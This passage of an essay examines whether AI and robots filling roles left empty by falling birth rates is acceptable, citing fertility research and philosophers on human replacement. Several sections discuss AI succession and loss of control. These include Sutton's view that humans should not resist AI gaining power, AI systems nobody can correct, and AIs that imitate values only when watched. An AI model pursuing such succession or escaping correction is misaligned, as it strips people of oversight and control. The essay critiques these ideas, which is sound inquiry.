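Women's work and pay improved relative to men's, as in the United States. Parents in places with more robots also spent more on each child's education, especially for sons, perhaps because they expected machines to take men's jobs. The number of boys fell about three times as much as the number of girls. In a separate study, the economists Giuntella, Lu and Wang found that births in China fell slightly and parents spent more time and money on each child, according to The Register's *Industrial Robots in China Push People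 Out of Jobs, Slash Wages*. *Crisis or New Norm?*, an August 2026 conference paper based on 53,230 survey responses, links higher robot density in a province to later and fewer marriages and to people wanting fewer children. It measures what people intend, and provinces with many robots differ from others in many ways.

European results are weaker and less consistent. *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023) found small effects that varied by region in Germany, France, Italy, Britain, Czechia and Poland. Fertility tended to fall with robot adoption in industrial regions and those with fewer graduates, and to rise in better-educated and growing regions. The paper's figures imply that in a German region where a quarter of people are highly educated, 100 more robots per 10,000 workers would lower the total fertility rate by only a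 few hundredths of a child. The researchers doubt that robots are the main reason for Europe's recent fertility decline. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* finds no overall effect on the age at which European women have their first child, though births came later in regions with many mid-skilled workers.

On this evidence, robots explain little of the fall in births. AI might matter more, because it affects the office jobs that young graduates hope for, and South Koreans in their twenties have already lost jobs in industries exposed to it. Couples who wait for a stable job before marrying may have children later, and a woman who has her first child at 36 instead of 31 is less likely to have a second.

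### Company and care without a family

Some people have children partly so that someone will look after them in old age, and a good care robot would weaken that motive. Indirect evidence suggests that the motive still affects births in rich countries. In the 1990s Italy cut some workers' expected pensions but not others'. The economists Francesco Billari and Vincenzo Galasso found that the workers who lost out then had more children. Care robots would work like a better pension, so they might lower births.

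AI companions could affect births earlier in life by taking the place of a partner, but nobody has yet measured whether they do. In Japan's 2021 national fertility survey, before today's chatbots existed, about 72% of unmarried men aged 18 to 34 and 64% of unmarried women had no partner. AI companions therefore cannot have caused most of this, though they could make being single more comfortable. But they might also give shy people practice in talking about themselves, and dating app algorithms already introduce many couples.

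### Time and money for children

Machines might raise births by doing the housework. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) cites a survey of 65 AI experts in Japan and Britain, who expected that within ten years machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks. The figure was 44% for housework and 28% for caring for people.

On these estimates, a mother who spends three hours a day on housework and five looking after a small child could use machines to save about 1.3 hours of housework and 1.4 hours of care. That is a lot of time in Japan, where women do about five times as much unpaid work as men, but she might not use it to have a second child. Household appliances helped many American women take paid jobs in the 20th century. Some economists also credited appliances with the baby boom, but Martha Bailey and William Collins found that the Amish, a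 North American religious group who use few of them, had a baby boom too.

AI could also shorten working hours, though Adserà cites research finding that some workers helped by AI end up working longer, partly because employers use AI to monitor them. AI may also help doctors choose embryos for fertility treatment, which already accounts for about one in ten Japanese births. This helps couples who have trouble conceiving, but not people who never marry.

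Higher income helps parents pay for children, but it also raises the pay they give up to look after them. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* models both effects and finds that AI raises fertility modestly unless it replaces workers much more easily than most estimates suggest. In the same model, longer lives lower fertility, because households save more for retirement and work more. The model may overstate the fertility gain from AI in Japan, because it assumes that people of working age own all the firms. In Japan, people over 60 hold well over half of household financial assets, so much of the profit from AI would go to people who are past having children.

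Giving young people a larger share of that profit seems the most promising way for machines to raise births. They could then take a year off without losing their income, and the state could pay for childcare without taxing their wages. But almost all richer countries have fewer children per woman than poorer ones, so I don't expect money alone to bring fertility back to replacement level.

### Spears and Geruso on depopulation

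Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, give a well-known warning about long-run population decline in their book *After the Spike* (2025). The spike is the shape of a graph of births per year over human history, which rises steeply and will fall just as steeply if fertility stays low. Their argument does not depend on machines. They offer no policies for raising births, according to an interview in Life & Letters (2025), a magazine of their university.

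Geruso and Spears (2023) calculate in *With a Whimper* that if the whole world's fertility settled at 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million a year by 2350. If fertility settled at 1.8 or 1.2 instead, there would still be only 20 or 30 billion future births.

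One concern about population decline is that a population of a few hundred million, or a few million, might be unable to keep a complex economy going or survive a disaster. Machine labour partly addresses the first danger but not the second. If a pandemic killed most of a small population, working machines might help the survivors but would not replace the people who died.

*After the Spike* is far more cautious than *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025), a paper that dates human extinction to 2394. The paper measures how the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 changed between 2020 and 2025, then continues that change for centuries. Data from five years that included a pandemic cannot support such a forecast.

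Since the arithmetic is secure, Spears and Geruso could be wrong only about whether fertility will stay below replacement and whether depopulation would be harmful. They write that no population with low fertility has yet returned to a rate high enough to prevent decline and kept it there, so a few countries doing so for a generation would be strong evidence against them. South Korea's rise to 0.8 births per woman in 2025 is far short of that. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, objects that the book dismisses the chance that later generations will want something different. The book does allow for it, citing a forecast that puts the chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300 at 90%. Even that may be too confident, since it covers people whose great-grandparents are not yet born. Spears and Geruso would be wrong about the harm if a much smaller population turned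 out to live well and safely.

### Jones on growth with fewer people

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, examined whether living standards could keep rising in a shrinking population in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In his model, growth comes from new ideas, and people produce the ideas. If A is the stock of ideas and N the number of people, ideas grow at the rate

(dA/dt) / A = αN / A^β

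where α is a constant and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. When N falls steadily towards zero, so does the growth rate. The stock of ideas approaches a ceiling, which is (1 + βg/η)^(1/β) times its present size, where g is today's growth rate of ideas and η is the yearly rate of population decline.

Suppose ideas and living standards are growing by 1% a year, the population is shrinking by 1% a year, and β is 3. Living standards then level off at about 1.59 times today's level (4^(1/3)), while the population keeps falling. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. In a version of his model where society chooses how many children to have, population and ideas can both keep growing if society acts early enough, but if it waits too long, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

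Jones named automation as a way out, because machines might produce ideas too. How many they would have to produce depends on whether they can make up for missing people. Suppose AI does a share s of research, and each year the amount of AI research grows by 10% while the number of human researchers falls by 1%. If more AI work can make up for less human work in the way economists usually model it, total research grows as long as 10s is greater than 1 − s, so AI needs to do only a little over 9% of it. But if every discovery needs some step that only a person can do, the shortage of people holds research back until AI can do that step.

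I think the growth of AI makes escape from the Empty Planet likely. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites an estimate that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, so the assumed 10% looks low. If output per person kept rising for decades while the number of human researchers fell, Jones's pessimistic case would be wrong.

Better living standards could also make depopulation easier to ignore. *Low Total Fertility in Simple Economic Systems* (2024) presents simulations in which wealth per person keeps rising as the population shrinks, and warns that this could lure a society towards extinction. Such simple simulations can't show that real people would respond this way, but the difficulty is real, because a country with full shops and reliable pensions may not see falling births as a problem.

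### Hanson on high-fertility groups

The economist Robin Hanson expects population decline to end when groups that still have large families grow enough to replace the majority. He argues that low fertility spreads with a shared global culture, and that a few groups avoid it by keeping apart from that culture. The usual examples are the Amish and Israel's Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews. Until such groups take over, he expects innovation nearly to stop as the world's population and economy shrink.

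A small group with a high birth rate can become large through compound growth. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number has been doubling roughly every 20 years. If that continued, there would be about 13 million after one century and about 410 million after two. With six children per woman, the group would hold its size even if only 35% of children stayed, and nearly 90% of Amish children do.

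The argument fails if the groups' own fertility falls, which has happened before. The Hutterites, another religious farming people in North America, had about ten children per woman in the middle of the 20th century and now have far fewer. In Utah, where Mormons have long been the majority, the fertility rate was above three around 1980 and is now below two. Hanson compares today's fertile groups to the early Christians, who came to dominate the Roman Empire, but historians disagree about how much Christianity grew through births and how much through conversion. If it grew mostly through conversion, the comparison is weak evidence for the effect of large families.

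Neither Japan nor South Korea has a large group like the Amish or Haredim, so a recovery there would have to come through migration or higher birth rates in the majority. Even if such groups inherit the world, as Hanson suggests, they might not take back the work from machines. The Amish usually leave school at about 14, and only about half of Haredi men in Israel have jobs. Machines could still run the power stations and hospitals even if the population were large.

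Population could also recover without people regaining their former roles, because the recovery would be slow. Even on Hanson's account, fertile groups need a century or two to make up for the decline elsewhere. In the example of a country where nobody was dismissed, people's share of the work fell from 95% to 19% in 40 years. By the time those groups inherited the town halls and factories, machines would have been running them for several generations.

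## Filling an empty role compared with pushing someone out

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, sees little to regret in machines taking over from a shrinking population. In *The Handoff to Bots* (2025), an essay published in The Technium on his website, he suspects that the world's population could start to fall as early as 2040. He wants robots and AI agents to take over the economy in time to keep living standards rising. He writes that the bots would replace "never-to-be-born humans", rather than living people or unborn ones.

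Most activity in this economy would not directly involve people. Robots would make goods for other robots, and AI agents would think mostly for other agents. Kelly still expects humans to benefit most, because the machines would support the few people who remained and leave them free for art, exploration and each other's company. In his view, nobody should do a job in which productivity matters.

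Kelly doesn't explain how an unborn person differs from a never-to-be-born one. The distinction makes sense if an unborn person is someone who would have existed without the machines, while a never-to-be-born person would not have existed either way. He has some evidence that today's missing workers would not have existed either way, since governments have paid for childcare, housing and cash bonuses without a lasting return to replacement-level fertility. Sweden around 1990 and the United States in 2006 and 2007 did briefly get back above that level, contrary to his claim that no country ever has. Research so far also supports him, because robots seem to explain little of the fall in births. If AI companions or the loss of first jobs turned out to lower births, machines would be replacing some people who would otherwise have been born.

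### The vacancy argument

Kelly states his conclusion without arguing for it step by step. Anyone who wants to defend it needs something like this:

1. Nobody holds the role that the machine takes over, and nobody else wants it.
2. The machine therefore takes nothing from any living person.
3. The people who might have held the role will never exist, and a person who never exists cannot lose anything.
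4. An action is wrong only if it makes some person worse off.
5. So it is not wrong to fill the role with a machine.
6. The same reasoning applies to every other empty role, so machines could fill all of them without anyone doing wrong.

Gradually replacing workers with machines seems innocent because it can happen without pushing anyone out. A factory that dismisses a 50-year-old welder to install a robot owes him an explanation, but if he retires at 65 and no one applies for his job, the factory can install the robot without owing anyone an explanation.

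Whether anybody wants a role is a factual question, and the answer varies by workplace. Philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist can lose anything.

### Empty roles and emptied ones

A landlord who has driven out a tenant cannot justify this to the tenant by saying that the flat was empty when the next one moved in. Similarly, an employer who offers 3.2 million yen a year when nearby employers pay 3.6 million has done much to cause the vacancy. A government that turns away qualified foreign cooks has also caused vacancies in kitchens, whatever its reasons.

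The cost of raising children empties roles more slowly. Some of the people who would have been 25 in 2050 will not exist because couples could not afford to have them. In Japan's 2021 national fertility survey, a little over half of the couples who expected to have fewer children than their ideal number said that raising and educating children cost too much. Those couples are living people who have lost something that mattered to them. A town hall that buys software in 2050 did not cause that loss, but a government that bought machines to put off dealing with school fees and housing would share responsibility for it.

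Some couples don't want children. The claim that a machine filling a job takes nothing from anybody is strongest when the job is empty because of choices like theirs and the employer has offered decent pay to anyone in the world who could come. Few actual vacancies meet both conditions, but an engineer's post in a remote village can come close.

#### People who are turned away

A machine can't take a job from a young woman who applied for it and got no answer, because she never held it. It can still leave her worse off. This doesn't ordinarily wrong her, since an employer with four posts and 40 applicants has to refuse 36 of them. But if a whole profession stops taking beginners, she loses the chance to enter it at all.

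She can lose this chance before any machine can do the work. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects companies to freeze hiring while they wait for "next year's better AI workers". The frozen post would look vacant in the firm's records, even though the firm was keeping her out only because of a forecast. Comparing applicants with openings, as described earlier, would show that people wanted the job.

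Timing also matters, because someone may want the role later. Suppose a town hall gets no applicants for a clerk's post in 2027 and gives the work to AI. A girl in the town is eight that year. In 2041 she is 22 and would like the job, but the office has no clerks to train her and has written all its procedures for software. It was true that nobody wanted the role when the work went to AI, but she has still lost an opening. Unlike people who are never born, she exists, and she was too young in 2027 to have agreed to the change.

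### People who never exist

The belief that an action is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off is one of several that philosophers call person-affecting views. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who helped shape this debate, described the basic intuition as "what is bad must be bad for someone", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. Jan Narveson, a Canadian philosopher, wrote in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

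Suppose a couple could give a child a good life and decide not to have one. On Narveson's view they have wronged nobody, because there is no child to complain. If they have a daughter and neglect her, she has a serious complaint. A clerk who might have been born in 2015 but wasn't is like the first child. She can't complain in 2040 that software is doing the job she would have done.

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing. Even if they are right, an employer who fills an empty post with a robot has not kept anyone from being born, so their objection applies more to low birth rates than to robots.

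#### Parfit's non-identity problem

Parfit found a serious problem with person-affecting views. In *The Further Future* (1983), a community chooses between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least two centuries. The Risky Policy gives a somewhat higher standard of living over that time but is dangerous later. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands.

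The choice of policy also affects who is born. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so a child conceived a few months later would have been somebody else. An energy policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy. If the victims' lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the Risky Policy did not make them worse off, but most people still think the community acted wrongly.

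The same difficulty arises for machine labour. Suppose a country hands its public offices to AI systems that nobody can later correct. Two centuries later, its citizens live under decisions they can neither question nor change. They can't say that the handover made them worse off, because without it other people would have been born instead. If actions are wrong only when they make someone worse off, the country did nothing wrong, which seems a good reason to think that principle is mistaken.

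The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several answers to the problem. Some philosophers accept that such choices are not wrong. Others hold that an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone, that it can harm people without leaving them worse off, or that the wrong lies in the chooser's reasons and attitudes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit proposed that when the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been, even though it is worse for nobody.

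His principle leaves open whether a country of 120 million is better than one of 60 million in which everyone lives equally well. A supporter of the vacancy argument could therefore say that we need not care how many people there are, but must care how well those who do exist will live. Many people's moral judgements seem to follow this view, though philosophers have found it hard to turn it into a consistent theory. On this view, employers would still have no obligation to workers who were never born, but they and their governments would be responsible for the conditions that machines create for everyone born later, which they could ignore under the original argument.

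### Blameless steps and what they add up to

Showing that a machine can fill one vacancy without harming anyone also doesn't show that machines could fill all of them harmlessly. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases each victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but together the torturers cause agony.

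Replacing workers with machines only as they retire can still do harm. Suppose a town office has 60 clerks and needs at least 12 who know the work, because with fewer it can't train newcomers or cope when the system fails. Machines can replace 48 retiring clerks without causing this problem, but after the 49th leaves, the office can no longer recover by itself. It would be odd to blame only the mayor who approved the 49th replacement, since it mattered only because of the 48 before it.

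Governments can usually see beyond a single retirement. The ministry group that told Japan's local governments in 2018 to prepare to work with half their staff was considering the whole series of retirements. For officials who have read an estimate of the total, "my step was small" is a poor excuse, and a government that can set a limit has less excuse than a village that can't. The result might be a misfortune that was nobody's fault if every mayor saw only one retirement at a time and nobody could have been expected to see more.

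A bad result doesn't always mean that somebody did wrong. A regional dialect can die out because more and more parents speak the national language at home to help their children at school. Those parents have wronged no one, but someone who loved the dialect can still be right that the region has lost something. The same might be true of a country where people have stopped doing most of what they used to do, though some thinkers deny that this would be a loss.

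### Those who would welcome replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes much further than Kelly. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once people can build artificial beings that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, the good and decent thing is to let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

Shiller starts from a principle that many people accept, that we should not benefit ourselves a little if doing so harms future generations far more, even when our choice affects who will be born. He uses climate change as his example. He then argues that no one has found a good reason to treat benefits differently from harms, so we should also greatly improve the lives of future generations when we can do so with little sacrifice. Human beings age, fall ill and are often cruel, and Shiller assumes that we could design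 artificial beings without these faults. He concludes that our successors should be artificial.

Humanity could shrink in what Shiller calls "a gradual petering out", with each generation much smaller than the last. He rules out force and suicide, and he wouldn't stop anyone from having children. South Korea's population would also peter out if its fertility rate stayed where it is, though people there aren't having fewer children for his reasons.

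Shiller responds to several objections. One is that imperfection may give human lives their depth, but designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections made their lives better. Another is that medicine could improve humans instead. He expects it to be easier to build new beings than to repair bodies that evolved for other purposes, and humans also need a lot of food and land. A third is that the world is richer for having humans in it. He replies that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities could remain.

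Shiller's argument depends on the machines having lives that can go well. He assumes that artificial minds can be conscious, but concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know. Nobody has shown that a bed sensor or a program that processes changes of address has any experiences. If such machines have none, then by Shiller's own reasoning replacing people with them would be a loss, because it would create no better lives in place of the human ones.

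Shiller's view is also hard to combine with Kelly's. If we are neutral about making happy people, we have no obvious reason to make happy machines. Shiller could reply that he only wants whoever comes next to be as well off as possible, which might be a reason to build artificial beings instead of having children. But where people are not having children anyway, nobody is choosing between the two, so his reply gives no reason to build anyone. If the happiness of beings who do not yet exist is a reason to create them, then the people who were never born in Japan and South Korea are a loss too.

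#### Successors and descendants

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), thinks succession will happen whatever we decide. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He expects the successors to be either AI or AI-enhanced humans.

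The weakest part of this argument is the claim that intelligence brings power. The cleverest people rarely run countries, and a clever adviser has only as much authority as others allow. Sutton's claim that no one can decide for the whole world is more convincing. But a country can still decide how much of its own administration to hand over to AI, though handing over less would make it somewhat less competitive.

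Sutton also thinks people should welcome the change. In *The future of AI*, a summary of a talk, he calls AI the next big step in the development of the universe and recommends meeting it with courage and pride. On a panel at the University of Toronto, he proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He told Patel that it is up to us whether we regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel answered that kinship offers little reassurance, because the Nazis were human, yet anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them.

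Sutton conceded that change should be voluntary. That condition is harder to meet than it looks when a country fills its vacancies with machines one at a time, because each buyer agrees only to their own machine and nobody votes on the combined result.

Robin Hanson, the economist who expects high-fertility groups to inherit the world, has also argued that AIs are literally our descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he defines genes as whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says we are now giving AIs our culture, including laughter, friendship, law and art, and that AIs will tend to pass it on when they build better AIs. He therefore considers it an evolutionary mistake to fear AIs for being strange, and compares it to banning space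 travel today in case our descendants in space one day outnumber those on Earth.

The comparison with families moving to space is weaker where few children are being born. If some families leave, those who stay on Earth still have children, and nobody has to choose between the two groups. In a country with 0.8 births per woman, AIs would carry on human culture in place of most of the children who might have done so. Hanson could say that this makes AI heirs even more welcome. But natural selection can only explain why people favour their descendants, not what they ought to value. A childless person who cares about her language and her town has no duty to care about them in the way that would spread her genes.

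Hanson's conclusion also depends on what the AIs inherit. A system that has learned to write sympathetic letters may not care about the people who receive them. His case is stronger for AIs that would still value friendship and law when nobody was checking than for AIs that only imitate how people talk about them.

### What people could lose without anyone wronging them

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to care about the human future that doesn't depend on the interests of people who never exist. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he argues that much of what we do now has value for us only because we expect other people to go on living after we die. The title refers to other people's lives after our own deaths.

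Scheffler asks us to imagine knowing that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after we die. Most people would be dismayed. Few would say it didn't matter because they would not be there, or add up the suffering and joy it would end to decide whether it was good news. Scheffler concludes that we care about more than our own experiences, and that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

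Then he asks which activities would still seem worth doing, using cancer research as an example. A cure may be decades away, and most of its value lies in helping patients over a long time, so with no future, scientists would have much less reason to continue. The same goes for other projects that take a long time to succeed or benefit many people for many years, such as building bridges and reforming institutions. He is less sure about music and literature, whose audience would not disappear at once.

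The asteroid also kills people we love, so it is hard to tell what else upsets us about it. Scheffler's other example avoids that problem and is closer to the situation in ageing countries. It comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one dies early but women stop having babies. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) quotes the novel's description of the "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise" that follows. Scheffler thinks people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, perhaps even food and the enjoyment of nature.

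This is a prediction about feelings, and a novel is weak evidence for it. People already know that human life will end one day, and few stop working because of it. Someone might also have a lifetime of worthwhile things to do even if there were no future generations, and still be right to mourn their absence. Japan and South Korea are far from having no births, and other countries will have people for centuries. But in some villages the youngest resident is over 60, and a farmer who maintains a shared irrigation channel there may already be wondering who it's for.

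A machine could keep the farmer's channel clear for decades after he dies. That would resolve his worry about who will do the work, but not the question of who will use the water. Machine labour can keep a project going without providing the people who made it worthwhile, and Scheffler's argument depends mostly on there being such people.

#### Artificial heirs

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher accepts that our lives get much of their meaning from those who come after us, but denies that these successors have to be biologically human. He would count artificial beings as successors if they perceived the world much as we do, shared a good part of our values and pursued similar plans. Such beings would also be less prone to disease, so a future that included them might be more secure than one that depended on human children alone. He concludes that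 we have reason to create them because doing so would add meaning to our own lives now.

This would help the farmer only if the artificial heirs themselves wanted water or cared about the village. Danaher's standard excludes most machines that now fill vacancies, such as leak-detection programs, because they care about nothing. The people Scheffler describes also want particular things to last, such as a temple festival or a family name. An artificial heir would have to value those things as its own, and people alive now would have to believe that it did.

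#### The value of humanity

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and wonders of nature are, and that someone who responds properly to this value will want humanity to survive. The features he finds special include complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. The philosopher James Fanciullo takes Frick to mean that humanity's value gives us moral reasons to prevent extinction.

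Depopulation alone would not trouble Frick much. Someone can cherish a thing without wanting more of it, so a smaller Japan need not be worse than today's. He would object if the population shrank to nothing, or if it survived without flourishing. He also imagines people living in separate generations, each starting from nothing with no knowledge of those before. He writes that the species would survive but lose much of what we mean by humanity. A country whose records and skills existed only in its machines would be moving in that direction, unless its people kept learning from the machines.

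In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four possible objections to people causing or allowing extinction. It would prevent future people from being born, and it would end rational life and civilisation. It could also bring pain and early death to living people, and it could traumatise them. She argues that only the harms to living people could make it wrong. If a country emptied through retirement and low birth rates, and nobody died early, the main objection left on her account would be the distress of those who lived through it. Scheffler gives some reason to expect that distress to be considerable.

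In her later work, Finneron-Burns asks what would count as the end of humanity. In *‘Humanity’*, she objects that Frick's comparison of humanity to a work of art is misleading because people die. She compares humanity to a forest. To make a forest last, someone has to plant new trees in it, but doesn't have to plant new forests.

She then describes cases in which people survive but humanity arguably does not. In one, only a man and a woman are left, who can feed themselves but not rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everybody's ability to reason, or people grow so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence. In a third, everyone lives in misery. She concludes that humanity means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it would end if AI replaced us, even if the machines could do everything we can. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby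 Ord disagree. Bostrom counts any intelligent life that originates on Earth as humanity, and Ord would include new kinds of moral agents.

To explain why bodies matter, Finneron-Burns uses a distinction from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. It may make no difference from the point of view of the universe whether humans or robots write the music, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. Shiller would call this a bias like racism. But racism harms people who already exist, while preferring human successors harms nobody as long as the artificial beings have not been built. Defenders of the vacancy argument can't reject this reply without giving up their own claim that beings who never exist cannot lose anything.

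Kinship gives humans reasons to prolong their species that a neutral observer might not share. Handfield, a philosopher who has asked how our species should end, thinks most reasons to prolong it are such reasons, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects neutral reasons to favour ending it sooner at some point, which could leave those generations with a painful conflict. Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, likewise argues that some of our strongest reasons come from what we already value. If these reasons depend on what living people value, those people can weigh them against other things they want, such as a carer at night.

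### Three cases

Whether it is acceptable for machines to fill an empty role depends partly on whether people consent to the change, can reverse it and control the machines. These conditions vary with the size of the gap being filled.

#### A night shift in a care home

Suppose a care home for 60 residents needs two carers each night. It has advertised one of the posts for a year at the going wage and found nobody, so it installs bed sensors that let one carer cover the whole building. The home has done little to cause the vacancy, because it does not control the insurance fees that restrict its pay or the visa limits on foreign carers.

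Installing the sensors wrongs none of the people who might have taken the job. The residents matter most here, and without the sensors some of them would lie on the floor after a fall until the carer came round. If the home could afford sensors but refused to install them out of loyalty to human work, it would probably be wronging the residents. The vacancy argument leaves out this reason for using machines.

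The home can ask each resident for consent, though a relative may have to decide for residents with dementia. A man who dislikes being monitored can have the sensor above his bed switched off, and the carer can look in on him instead. His consent means less if the only alternative is no help at all, but it still matters. The home can also go back to two staff fairly easily, since it needs only one more person. The carer stays in control, deciding which alarms to answer and ignoring any that are faulty. Some residents will miss having a second person with time to sit with them when they couldn't sleep, so the home should keep advertising the post.

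#### A village office with no applicants

Suppose the last general clerk in a village of 1,500 people retires, nobody applies for the job, and an AI system takes over registrations and benefits. Besides doing these tasks, the clerk held authority over her neighbours, so her role was of a different kind from the night carer's.

Individual residents can't opt out of the register, so the council has to consent for everyone, and those who voted against have to live with the result. The decision also affects people who can't vote yet. If six children are born in the village each year, 120 will be born over the next 20 years and grow up under an arrangement they didn't choose. This is a reason for the council to make the decision expire every four years, so that it has to vote again. Each vote means little unless the village could still end the arrangement, and it may be many years before anyone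 could do the work again.

The answer might therefore depend on who controls the system. If the supplier sets the rules and the council cannot read them, the company has in effect become the village's unelected clerk. If a named official in a neighbouring city can overrule the system and hear appeals in person, people still hold the authority and the machine only does the tasks. The village would wrong nobody by accepting that arrangement, but it might wrong its own children by accepting control by the supplier, even though no one applied for the job.

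#### A whole economy

Suppose a country fills its vacancies with machines for two or three generations, and nobody ever loses a job to one. Machines now do nearly all the work, mostly for one another, and the population is a third of its former size and still shrinking. This is close to the world that Kelly recommends.

Nobody has consented to the overall change either. People voted for care robots, software and cheaper goods, but never on whether the country should run without its people. The country could hold a referendum, but the young people with the most at stake would be a small minority of voters. Reversing the change would take far longer than in the village, because the country would first have to rebuild its population.

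Kelly says that all of this serves human progress, but he also writes that people would build the economy around the machines' needs. Both can be true only while people decide which of those needs to meet. Suppose nine tenths of the country's electricity goes to factories that make parts for other factories. If the public votes for cheaper heating and more electricity goes to homes as a result, people still run the economy and benefit from it, as Kelly hopes. If the vote changes nothing, people might still live well, but only as long as the system happens to leave them enough. Kelly offers no mechanism to ensure that the vote would work, and the loss of influence described earlier could make it ineffective without anyone intending that.

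The argument also changes if the machines are the kind of beings that Shiller and Danaher hope for. People can decline to build such beings without wronging anybody, but once the beings exist and have lives that can go well or badly, they have claims too. Switching them off to give work back to humans might then be as wrong as pushing a person out of a job, or much worse. If a country filled its empty roles with such beings, they could have as good a claim to those roles as anyone.
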